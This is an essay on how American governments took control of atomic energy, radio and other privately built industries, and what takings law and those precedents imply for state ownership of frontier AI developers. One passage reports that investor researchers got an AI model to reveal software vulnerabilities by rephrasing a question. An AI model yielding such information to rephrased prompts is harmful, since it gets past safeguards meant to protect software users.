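# How states took control of atomic energy, radio, railroads, utilities and patents, and what that implies for the ownership of frontier AI

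## What an owner controls and how a state can take it away

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at any given time. A handful of companies build it, mostly with private money, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's proposed public share offering. Does investing that much give a company and its backers lasting control over what they have built?

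Governments have limited private control of earlier technologies in several ways. Private investors built most American railroads and power companies, and public authorities later told them whom to serve and what to charge. Private owners of American radio stations can broadcast only while they hold a federal licence. The federal government at first kept nuclear technology for itself, ran the railroads during the First World War, and has let manufacturers use inventions against the patent holder's wishes. Some owners lost control but kept earning a steady profit, others got a single payment, and some got nothing. For AI, control and financial return are therefore separate questions, because a government can take one and leave the other.

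### The parts of ownership

Lawyers more often describe ownership as a bundle of separable rights than as the single relation between a person and a thing assumed in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) cites the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré for this analysis. His list, given in Harvard teaching notes hosted by the Ames Foundation, begins with the rights to possess a thing, to use it, to manage it (decide who else may use it and how), to draw income from it, and to consume or destroy it.

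Five parts of ownership matter most for a technology company. Four are control rights, meaning powers to decide. Use is the power to decide what happens to the asset, such as whether to train an AI model further, release it or withdraw it. Exclusion is the power to keep other people from running or copying it. Pricing is the power to set what customers pay, and sale is the power to pass the asset to a new owner. The fifth part, income, is the financial return.

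Philosophers disagree about which right is central to ownership. Many say it is the right to exclude other people, while some, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how a thing is used. The disagreement matters for AI because a government could limit either right. It could force a developer to share its model with competitors, which would limit exclusion, or ban certain uses of the model, which would limit agenda-setting. In either case, it could plausibly claim to have left the company's ownership intact.

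There is no sharp point at which private property becomes public. The encyclopedia's example is a building in a historic district, whose owner may run it as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not replace it with a skyscraper. The building is still private property, but if public agencies also made most of the other decisions about it, the owner would be closer to a steward carrying out society's choices. Private ownership also depends on the state from the beginning, since the police evict workers who occupy a factory against the owner's will. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that shareholders rely on the state as well, because limited liability, the rule that they can lose no more than they invested, is a privilege the state grants on the assumption that someone regulates or insures the harm a firm may do.

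### Seven instruments

Governments have mainly used seven instruments to remove some or all of these rights.

- A state monopoly reserves a technology to the state, so that private firms can work on it only as the state's contractors.
- A licence is a permission, usually for a fixed term and on conditions, without which a firm may not operate.
- A duty to serve obliges a firm to accept all comers on published, non-discriminatory terms; a transport or communications firm under this duty is a common carrier.
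- Regulated profit means that a public body sets a firm's prices so as to allow a certain return on the capital invested in it.
- Temporary seizure puts a business under state operation for a limited time, while the owners keep the title.
- Purchase transfers the title to the state for a payment, with or without the owner's consent.
- A compulsory licence lets someone else use a patented invention for a fee, without the owner's consent.

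The table shows what a private owner can still do under each instrument in its usual form.

| Instrument | Decide the use | Keep others out | Set the price | Draw the income | Sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State monopoly | No | No | No | No, beyond a contractor's fee | No |
| Licence | Within the licence's terms | Yes | Usually | Yes | With the state's consent |
| Duty to serve | In part: the firm cannot close or change its business at will | No | In part: the same published price for all | Yes | Usually |
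| Regulated profit | Mostly | Yes, unless a duty to serve also applies | No | Up to the allowed return | Often only with consent |
| Temporary seizure | Not until the state returns the business | Not until then | Not until then | Compensation in place of profit | Yes, subject to the seizure |
| Purchase | No | No | No | No: one payment instead | No |
| Compulsory licence | Yes | Not against the licensee | No: an agreement, agency or court sets the fee | The fee | Yes |

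States combine these instruments. An American electric utility, for example, has typically had a licence, a duty to serve and a regulated profit at the same time. The licence is also harsher than its row suggests, because if the state declines to renew it, the owner keeps equipment that it is not allowed to switch on and ordinarily has no claim to payment.

A state can also buy part of a company. In 2025 the US government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its shares and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A stake like that gives the state some of the income and almost none of the control, roughly the reverse of a licence.

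### Regulating property and taking it

Three legal powers stand behind the instruments. The account here is of American law, since most of the leading developers are American companies.

The first is the power to regulate. The states have a general authority, called the police power, to make rules for health, safety and welfare, and Congress can make much the same rules under its power over interstate commerce. Regulation can extend to prices, though courts long allowed price regulation mainly for businesses "affected with a public interest". A rule may cost an owner a lot of money without the state having to compensate them. According to Justia's *When Property is Taken*, judges for years wrote in broad terms that nobody could claim damages for a regulation meant to secure the common welfare.

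Eminent domain is the government's power to take property. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government may take property only for public use and must pay just compensation, normally the market price. The Heritage Foundation's *Takings Clause* places this power in Congress rather than the executive, so a president who wanted to take over an AI company would need a statute authorizing it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Takings Clause* explains that the government takes property when it takes away the owner's rights in it, even if it doesn't physically remove anything. Sometimes the government starts the court case and offers payment. In other cases the owner sues, claiming that the government has already taken the property without admitting it, which the Congressional Research Service calls inverse condemnation.

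Courts draw the line between regulating and taking in inverse condemnation cases. In Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon (1922), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that goes "too far" counts as a taking. It identified factors for judging this in Penn Central v. New York City (1978), after the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Court weighed the owner's economic loss, the expectations on which it had invested and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the company could still run the terminal at a reasonable return.

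Physical appropriation is easier to classify. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), raisin growers challenged an order to hand over part of their crop to a federal reserve, and the Court held that the government must pay for property it takes this way. But in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Court had remarked that owners of commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. An owner's claim to payment therefore depends heavily on the form of the order. A developer ordered to give the government a copy of its model would have a strong claim, if a court accepted the model as property, but one ordered to stop offering the model to the public would have a much weaker claim, even though the ban might well cost it more.

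Something close to the second case happened in June 2026. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company took both offline. Media reports cited in the article say that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had brought the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor. Ownership of the models did not change, and by September the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.1. David Linthicum, an analyst interviewed for the article, thought that investors in these companies should have expected government intervention. If a court agreed, the investors' expectations would do little to support a claim for compensation.

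The episode also qualifies the Common Dreams essay's complaint that the United States has no system for licensing frontier AI, testing it independently or halting it. No such system existed in June, but the government used export law after the models were already on sale, and for a time this had much the same effect as a power to halt them. A licensing system would raise its own legal problems, one of them procedural. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because from then on it could not take that interest away without due process.

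Companies have already tried the takings argument against technology laws. TikTok used it against the 2024 act that required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. *TakeTok* analyses the claim, which a federal appeals court rejected in December 2024 because the act had not deprived TikTok of all economic value. Elon Musk's xAI raised a similar objection to a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. According to Lawfare, xAI argues that this information is a trade secret and that forcing its disclosure is an uncompensated taking.

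The third power is to attach conditions to public money, public land or a permit. It is the gentlest of the three in form, since a firm can refuse the offer, but accepting can greatly weaken a later claim for compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto had given the government secret test data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. It held that the company could have a claim over data submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not over data submitted when it knew that the government might disclose them. In Nollan (1987) and Dolan (1994), the Court limited conditions on building permits, requiring them to be connected with the permit's purpose and roughly proportionate to the project's effects.

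Governments have plenty to offer AI developers in such bargains. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists public computing capacity, energy support, defence contracts and access to chips as things that governments give developers, and suggests asking in return for small non-voting stakes, cheap computing for universities or safety testing. A government can also stop buying from a company. When Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed in early 2026 over the terms on which the military could use Claude, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. It had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to make Anthropic change its terms (jhallard, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*).

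### What a frontier developer owns

A frontier developer's main product is a set of model weights, the numbers set during training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a state could take a copy and leave the company with the original. The company could still use its model but would lose the power to exclude others, which is most of what makes the weights valuable.

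Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, belongs largely to other firms. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and its suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. A state that took over the company without its suppliers would take on its commitments but get almost no data centres.

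Training data are a weaker asset because others dispute the developers' right to them. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), calls the models a product of humanity's collective knowledge, which the companies mostly used without permission or payment. Contracts with customers are more secure, and they brought Anthropic $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Developers also rely on what their staff know about training a model, much of which is not written down. Researchers can resign if a government seizes their office, and jhallard treats their tacit knowledge as a limit on nationalization.

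The people who fund a frontier AI company do not necessarily control it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, divides its common stock into five classes. Public investors will buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven founders together hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to income. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as Class A but ordinarily no vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this design with the arrangements that keep Zuckerberg and Musk in charge of their companies. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the majority of the directors.

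By Mint's reading, an Anthropic founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock he or she holds at the offering before losing a say over the Class F share. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Employees also have some control over the models themselves. An article in Lawfare points out that developers' employees write most "AI constitutions", the documents that set out what values a model should have. Anthropic's investors have thus bought a claim on income with limited influence over how the technology is used, and they did so before any government asked for a share of the income or the influence.

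### What a precedent can show

Precedents show what states have done to private owners, and sometimes that the courts let them, but not whether a state should do the same to frontier AI developers. The people now arguing about that mostly rely on other reasons. Sanders argues that it is fair for the public to share the wealth because it supplied the raw material. President Trump, who was also open to partial public ownership in June 2026, spoke of a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The proposal in Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* depends on the companies failing financially. Adam Thierer objects in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls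 for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

The history of railroad rates shows that American courts have allowed a public body to set the prices of privately financed companies, and under what conditions. Price control could be lawful and still have been bad for the railroads, and anyone who wants it for AI still has to show that a developer resembles a railroad in the ways that mattered to the courts. Failed attempts at state control also have limited implications. For example, a judgment against a president who acted without Congress does not decide what Congress itself could authorise.

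## The state monopoly on atomic energy

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on 1 August of that year, the American government owned nearly all of the country's nuclear industry until 1954. It owned the plants that made the explosive material for atomic bombs and the material itself, and it controlled what anyone could publish about either. A new Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent, ran the enterprise. Congress relaxed the monopoly in stages until 1964. People who want the government to control frontier AI often cite the monopoly as a model.

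### What Congress reserved in 1946

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a chain reaction, each releasing particles that split others. Congress called such substances fissionable material and named two, plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope 235, the rare form that splits easily. Producing either in quantity took enormous plants, so the plants were the point of control, the scarce thing a state must hold to control a technology.

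Section 4 of the Act made the Commission "the exclusive owner" of facilities for producing fissionable material and made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, for anyone else to own one. The only exception was for research facilities too small, in the Commission's opinion, to yield enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract, but they needed permission to subcontract any of the work and had to accept frequent inspections and the Commission's safety and security rules.

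Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material within American jurisdiction, including any produced later. Anyone who owned some when the Act took effect, or who lawfully made some in privately financed research, had a right to just compensation. The Commission could let such a person keep the material in a laboratory, but the government still owned it. Under Section 13, the Commission decided the amount of compensation, and a former owner who thought it too low received half at once and could sue for the rest.

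Congress regulated uranium and thorium ore less strictly. Private owners kept their mines but needed a licence to transfer mined ore, and the Commission could buy or condemn what it needed. On public land, Congress reserved the deposits for the United States, subject to existing claims. If the Commission took ore mined there, it had to pay the miner for finding and extracting it, including a profit, but not for the value of the ore in the ground.

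Under section 7, anyone who wanted to use atomic energy, or to build equipment that used it, needed a licence, with exemptions for research and medical treatment. Before licensing a new industrial use, the Commission had to report to the president on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and the president had to send the report to Congress with his recommendations. Congress then had ninety days in session to legislate before the Commission could issue the licence. Licences were non-exclusive, ran for a fixed period, and could be revoked at any time. The Commission also had to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the activity might foster a monopoly.

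In principle this could have allowed private nuclear power, but another sentence of section 7 largely prevented it. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, except as the rules on research and government plants allowed. A power reactor that runs on ordinary or slightly enriched uranium turns some of it into plutonium, so a company that built one would have owned a production facility, which section 4 forbade. Utilities could buy surplus energy from the Commission's own plants but could not build power reactors themselves.

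Section 10 defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. The definition applied regardless of who had found the information or how. A physicist working alone, without any government documents, could therefore write down something that was illegal to reveal, and lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. Contractors and licensees had to keep their staff away from restricted data until the FBI had investigated them and the Commission had cleared them.

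The government tested the rule in court in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

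Congress promised compensation for property taken under section 5, such as plutonium, and for patents restricted under section 11. It made no such promise for section 10, which restricted information, so a firm that could no longer sell or publish what it knew had no claim against the government under the Act.

### A monopoly with few private owners

These rules were drastic, but hardly any company lost property because of them. The federal government had paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. It already owned the main plants in 1946, and the Act mostly moved them from the Army to the Commission.

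Private companies had nonetheless done much of the work. Daniel Poneman, who was deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that President Roosevelt enlisted companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to work under federal supervision because he knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to succeed alone.

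DuPont's contract for Hanford, the site in Washington State where the project made plutonium, is the best-known example. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* describes three reactors, a factory for uranium fuel and two large chemical plants for extracting plutonium. DuPont was very reluctant to take the job. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, issued a letter of intent on 1 December 1942, and a full contract later replaced it. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, the government agreed to pay DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused to make a profit this time. Any patent rights from the project went to the government, and DuPont's president said the company did not intend to stay in the atomic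 weapons business.

In return, the government took on the unusual hazards of the work. A participant's memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, recounts that Roosevelt initialled his approval of this arrangement on a letter and that DuPont received a copy. According to the memoir, DuPont collected its dollar soon after Japan surrendered, and government auditors objected because the contract had not yet expired. Time's *how to make a buck* instead reports that the government took until 1950 to pay. By then General Electric was running Hanford, and DuPont had agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms: a one-dollar fee, all costs paid, and all patents and discoveries to the government.

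DuPont put its engineers and its reputation into Hanford, but very little of its own capital. It had given up the patents and any share in the plants before Congress passed the 1946 Act. The Act is therefore much better evidence of how a state can organise an industry it has paid for than of what happens when a state takes over an industry that private investors have built. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* similarly says that control was more straightforward in the nuclear case than it is for AI because states had developed the technology.

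### How the monopoly loosened

By the early 1950s critics complained that the Act left private companies almost no role in civilian nuclear power. The Eisenhower administration wanted a civilian industry, partly to show some return on what the government had spent on weapons, and the Commission sent Congress draft amendments in 1953. The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* included a programme "to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, as far as national security allowed. A company could now own and operate a reactor under a licence from the Commission.

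Congress declared it essential to the common defence that the United States keep title to all "special nuclear material", its new name for fissionable material. A utility could own a power station worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had to lease the uranium that ran it. Licensees could not transfer their licences without the Commission's consent. If Congress declared a war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back the fuel or order a plant to operate, and would owe compensation only for the damage this caused.

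Private plants were slow to appear. The reactor at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957, belonged to the Commission, and the local utility bought its steam. The first large station that a utility financed itself, Dresden in Illinois, opened in 1960. That year the country had three reactors generating commercial power.

Fear of accidents was one reason for the delay. Several research reactors had already had accidents, some with partial meltdowns, and claims from an accident at a power reactor could ruin its owner. A 1957 study by the Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor near a city would kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. In the Price-Anderson Act of that year, Congress required operators to buy the available insurance, committed the government to pay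 the next $500 million, and capped liability at the total of $560 million. People harmed in a worse accident would have had to ask Congress for more. Congress passed the act for ten years and has kept renewing it. As at Hanford, private companies took part once the government had accepted most of the risk they could not insure.

Before 1964, the government leased uranium to reactor operators, so it financed their fuel, and utilities did not own one of the main things their business depended on. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 let companies own their fuel and let the Commission enrich privately owned uranium for a fee, which it began doing in 1969. The government kept control of enrichment until 1998, long after it had allowed private ownership of reactors and fuel, when it sold its enrichment business to private investors.

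The number of operating reactors rose to about 20 by 1970 and reached 112 in 1990. The 1964 law was at most part of the cause, because the order usually taken as the start of the commercial boom, for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, came in December 1963. General Electric had offered to build the whole plant for a fixed price. Manufacturers lost money on such offers, but utilities found them attractive and ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

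Private investors in these plants received much more than DuPont had. They owned the plants, could earn a return on them and had their liability capped. But they held all this under a licence that the Commission could revoke or, in an emergency, suspend. An article in The National Interest (2025) credits the 1954 framework, with its single federal regulator, for American leadership in both civilian and military nuclear technology.

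### What the monopoly cost

Britain and Canada contributed scientists, technology and materials to the Manhattan Project, and their governments had wartime agreements with Washington about sharing nuclear technology after the war. Section 10 overrode these agreements. It forbade any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and the rules on restricted data also cut off weapons information. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised, since he made the agreements without the Senate. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, told Churchill in 1952 that it would not have passed if the senators had seen the 1943 agreement.

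Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Co-operation on nuclear weapons resumed in 1958, after Congress amended the law again. Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, the country that most worried Congress, which had tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the wartime project.

The other drawback was a delay to civilian nuclear power, though people disagree about how much the law was to blame. An essay on OODA Loop, a technology and security site, treats the Commission as a warning against nationalization and argues that AI should develop through experiment and market demand under light regulation. The text of the Act partly supports this view. For eight years no company could build an ordinary power reactor for itself, and engineers outside the Commission's programme could not lawfully learn much of what they needed to design one. The Commission put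 weapons first, as Congress expected.

Evidence from the companies suggests that cost, rather than the legal monopoly, held back private nuclear power. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission gave several groups of utilities and manufacturers access to secret information to study the prospects for power reactors. They reported that a reactor selling only electricity would be unprofitable, but that one might be profitable if the government also bought its plutonium. Reactors had to compete with cheap American coal and oil. After Congress removed the legal barrier in 1954, utilities still waited for public subsidies and the liability cap, and nearly a decade passed before they ordered reactors in large numbers.

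Other countries' experience also makes it hard to blame public ownership itself, because some states got nuclear electricity early from their own plants. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station at Calder Hall in 1956, though Calder Hall also made plutonium for weapons.

The Act's ban on private reactors lasted eight years, but it probably delayed them by considerably fewer. Part of the remaining delay came from the public owner's priorities, which Congress could have changed without selling anything. A government AI project that developed models mainly for the military could likewise hold back commercial uses, even if it were technically excellent.

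### Proposals for AI on the atomic model

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company affiliated with Caltech, made an early case for copying the Atomic Energy Commission. In a 2023 Politico essay, reprinted by Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, he proposed a "Humane AI Commission" that would take the most advanced models away from the large technology companies. He reasoned that nobody, including the engineers, understands how these systems work, so disclosure rules would reveal little and Congress could not write safeguards fast enough. He also thought the public had earned a say because taxpayers had funded seven decades of AI research. He cited Roosevelt's treatment of General Motors and the Kaiser shipyards in the Second World War as a precedent for federal control, though much of that production ran on government contracts, as Hanford did.

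Jennings has since moved to a milder position. According to Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like* (June 2026), he now favours a system like the one for new medicines, in which companies would keep owning and selling their models but would have to persuade a panel of experts that the most powerful ones are safe before releasing them. This is closer to the licensed reactors of 1954 than to the monopoly of 1946. Others still want full public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

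Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, because no private company could protect such a technology from foreign spies or be trusted with it alone. He was less interested in who would own the companies, and suggested that they might join voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture with the government, making the work a national security project in practice.

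The security argument has some support elsewhere. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race for AI "Manhattan Project 2".

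Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a national project of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They grant that a single project could apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to terrorists. They still rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of a permanent authoritarian regime as high, because the government would be racing other countries, and they recommend an international halt instead. They leave the question of how a central project would bring in existing AI companies, among others, for further research.

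That question hardly arose in 1946. Poneman's plan relies on the Department of Energy, but he thinks the analogy with the Manhattan Project "breaks down rather quickly" because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. He wants the department's 17 national laboratories, which contractors run much as DuPont ran Hanford, to work alongside private AI companies. The laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience of protecting secrets. They also know how to help competing firms without passing one firm's designs to another, as the Idaho National Laboratory does for developers of new reactors. He would add a comprehensive law on the use and export of AI, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

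The researchers who coined the term "soft nationalization" extend this objection. They argue that frontier AI has drawn more than a trillion dollars of private funding, and that companies such as Google and Microsoft have built AI so deeply into their other businesses that the state could not easily remove it. They also argue that a forced transfer would bring lawsuits and political resistance and disrupt the whole technology industry. They expect the government to use a growing set of narrower powers, such as security rules, limits on customers, control of chips and sometimes shareholdings, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

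Their argument is strongest on cost. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money, a fraction of what Anthropic alone has raised. If Congress gave a new commission title to all frontier model weights, as section 5 did with plutonium, the government would probably have to pay the owners market value. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Ufberg interviewed, considers outright purchase implausible because of the cost and because the government would probably damage what it was buying.

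One commenter on the soft nationalization proposal replied that all this treats AI as a normal technology, and that a government that truly feared superhuman AI would find a way through the legal and financial difficulties. This is a fair point about speed, since Congress passed the 1946 Act within a year of Hiroshima. It is weaker on money, because the Fifth Amendment would still require even a frightened Congress to compensate owners for property it took.

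Staff are another difficulty. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their companies not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In the same report, Katherine Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, was asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to a human-level AI. She said no, and added, "We control which models we deploy". DuPont had no such control over the plutonium it made at Hanford.

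Unlike the bomb, frontier AI has customers. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the history of nuclear weapons comparable to the public release of a powerful and improvable tool. A government that took over a frontier developer would have to decide whether to keep serving the businesses that rely on its models.

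Government ownership of plants and material would therefore be the hardest part of the 1946 Act to repeat for AI, whether or not AI has an equivalent of uranium. The rules on licences and information would cost the government much less. Congress could require a report and a waiting period before the release of a new kind of model, as section 7 did for new uses of atomic energy. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 already provides for a 30-day federal review of advanced models before release, although Ufberg notes that Senator Sanders criticised it for being voluntary. Secrecy rules like those in section 10 would go further, since the government could classify a company's training methods without buying anything. But much of that knowledge is already published or known to people who change employers, and in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*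 once the information had become public.

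## Radio licences that confer no ownership

In radio, unlike atomic energy, private investors had built most of the country's stations before Congress settled the terms of control. They kept their studios, transmitters and towers, but Congress refused them ownership of their frequencies.

### From the Navy to the Radio Act of 1927

Congress first required licences in *An Act To regulate radio communication* (1912), four months after the Titanic sank. Anyone sending radio signals across state lines needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, who could revoke it for cause. An unlicensed operator risked a $500 fine and losing the equipment. Every licence had to state that in war or public peril the president could close the station, or let a government department run it, with just compensation to the owner.

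President Wilson used this power when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and the Navy ran or shut down the private stations. In December 1918 the Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to make naval control permanent. Radio companies objected, as did the amateurs whom the government had ordered off the air, and a House committee shelved the bill in January 1919.

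Naval officers still wanted to keep the British Marconi company from dominating American overseas radio. When General Electric was about to sell Marconi its best long-distance transmitter, the officers persuaded General Electric not to. In October 1919 General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American subsidiary. RCA's charter capped foreign shareholdings at 20%, and an admiral sat in on its board meetings. The government thus got a national radio company without buying it. Marconi lost control of its American business but was paid for its shares, and the subsidiary's other shareholders received stock in RCA.

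Broadcasting to the public then grew much faster than lawmakers had anticipated. The Commerce Department issued five licences in its new broadcasting category in November 1921 and another 453 by July 1922. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, tried to keep order by assigning wavelengths and hours. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

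The Secretary of Commerce lost the rest of his authority over radio in 1926. Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, had a licence to broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. It broadcast at other hours and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge James Wilkerson found for the company because Congress had written its regulations into the 1912 Act and had given the Secretary no power to add to them. He also saw a constitutional difficulty in letting an official divide time between Zenith and General Electric without a standard set by Congress.

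William Donovan, the acting attorney general, reached the same conclusion that summer, and stations began to choose their own frequencies, power and hours. In November an Illinois court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency, partly because the newspaper had used its frequency first and spent money building an audience there. If other courts had followed, early broadcasters might have ended up owning their frequencies. Within a month, in December 1926, Congress passed a joint resolution, reproduced in notes to the U.S. Code, that limited broadcasting licences to ninety days and made applicants waive any claim to a wavelength.

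The *United States Radio Act of 1927* made this policy permanent. Congress provided for the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof", and created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to license stations for up to three years. Every applicant had to sign the waiver. The Commission had to refuse a licence to anyone whom a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio communication after the Act took effect.

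The new Commission faced more stations than the channels could hold. It could not buy out the surplus because, as the *FRC Annual Report* (1927) noted, the law made no provision for federal acquisition or condemnation. But it could move stations, cut their hours or refuse to renew their licences, and the waiver left their owners little ground for demanding payment.

### What a station licence grants

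The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the Commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over telephones and telegraphs. Congress carried over most of the 1927 licensing rules, which are now in Title 47 of the U.S. Code. A station owner encounters them in roughly this order.

1. The applicant waives any claim to a frequency based on having used it before, with or without a licence.
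2. It gives the FCC facts about its citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. Foreign governments cannot hold a licence, and the law limits foreign shareholdings in broadcasters.
3. The FCC decides whether a grant would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Opponents may file a petition to deny the application, and if they raise a substantial question of fact the FCC must hold a hearing, at which the applicant ordinarily bears the burden of proof.
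4. The licence runs for a fixed term, now at most eight years for a broadcaster, and gives no right to the frequency after that.
5. At the end of the term the owner applies for renewal.
6. An owner who wants to sell the station, or control of the company that holds the licence, needs the FCC's approval first.

The president also still has emergency power over stations. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934*, no president has used the 1934 Act to take control of all users of radio frequencies.

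Two Supreme Court cases show that a station owner's investment gave little protection under this system. In the first, Nelson Brothers, a station in Gary, Indiana, applied for a frequency shared by two Chicago stations. The Commission gave the Gary station the frequency and ended both Chicago licences because Illinois had more than its share of radio service and Indiana had less. The Court upheld the decision in 1933 (opinion reprinted in NAB, 1933). Chief Justice Hughes wrote that broadcasters had invested subject to the government's paramount authority over radio, so they had no right superior to it.

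The second case was *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). In 1936, a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to open a station there. Sanders Brothers already ran one at a loss just across the Mississippi and argued that the area had too little advertising and talent to support two stations. The Commission licensed the newspaper anyway, and an appeals court overturned the grant because the Commission had made no finding on the harm to Sanders Brothers.

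The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. Justice Roberts wrote that Congress meant to protect the public, and had left each broadcaster "to survive or succumb" by the appeal of its programmes. Economic injury to a rival was therefore not in itself a reason to refuse a licence, though the Commission could consider whether competition would ruin both stations and leave listeners without a service. Roberts also wrote that a licence gave nobody "anything in the nature of a property right", since licences were short, could be revoked and need not be renewed.

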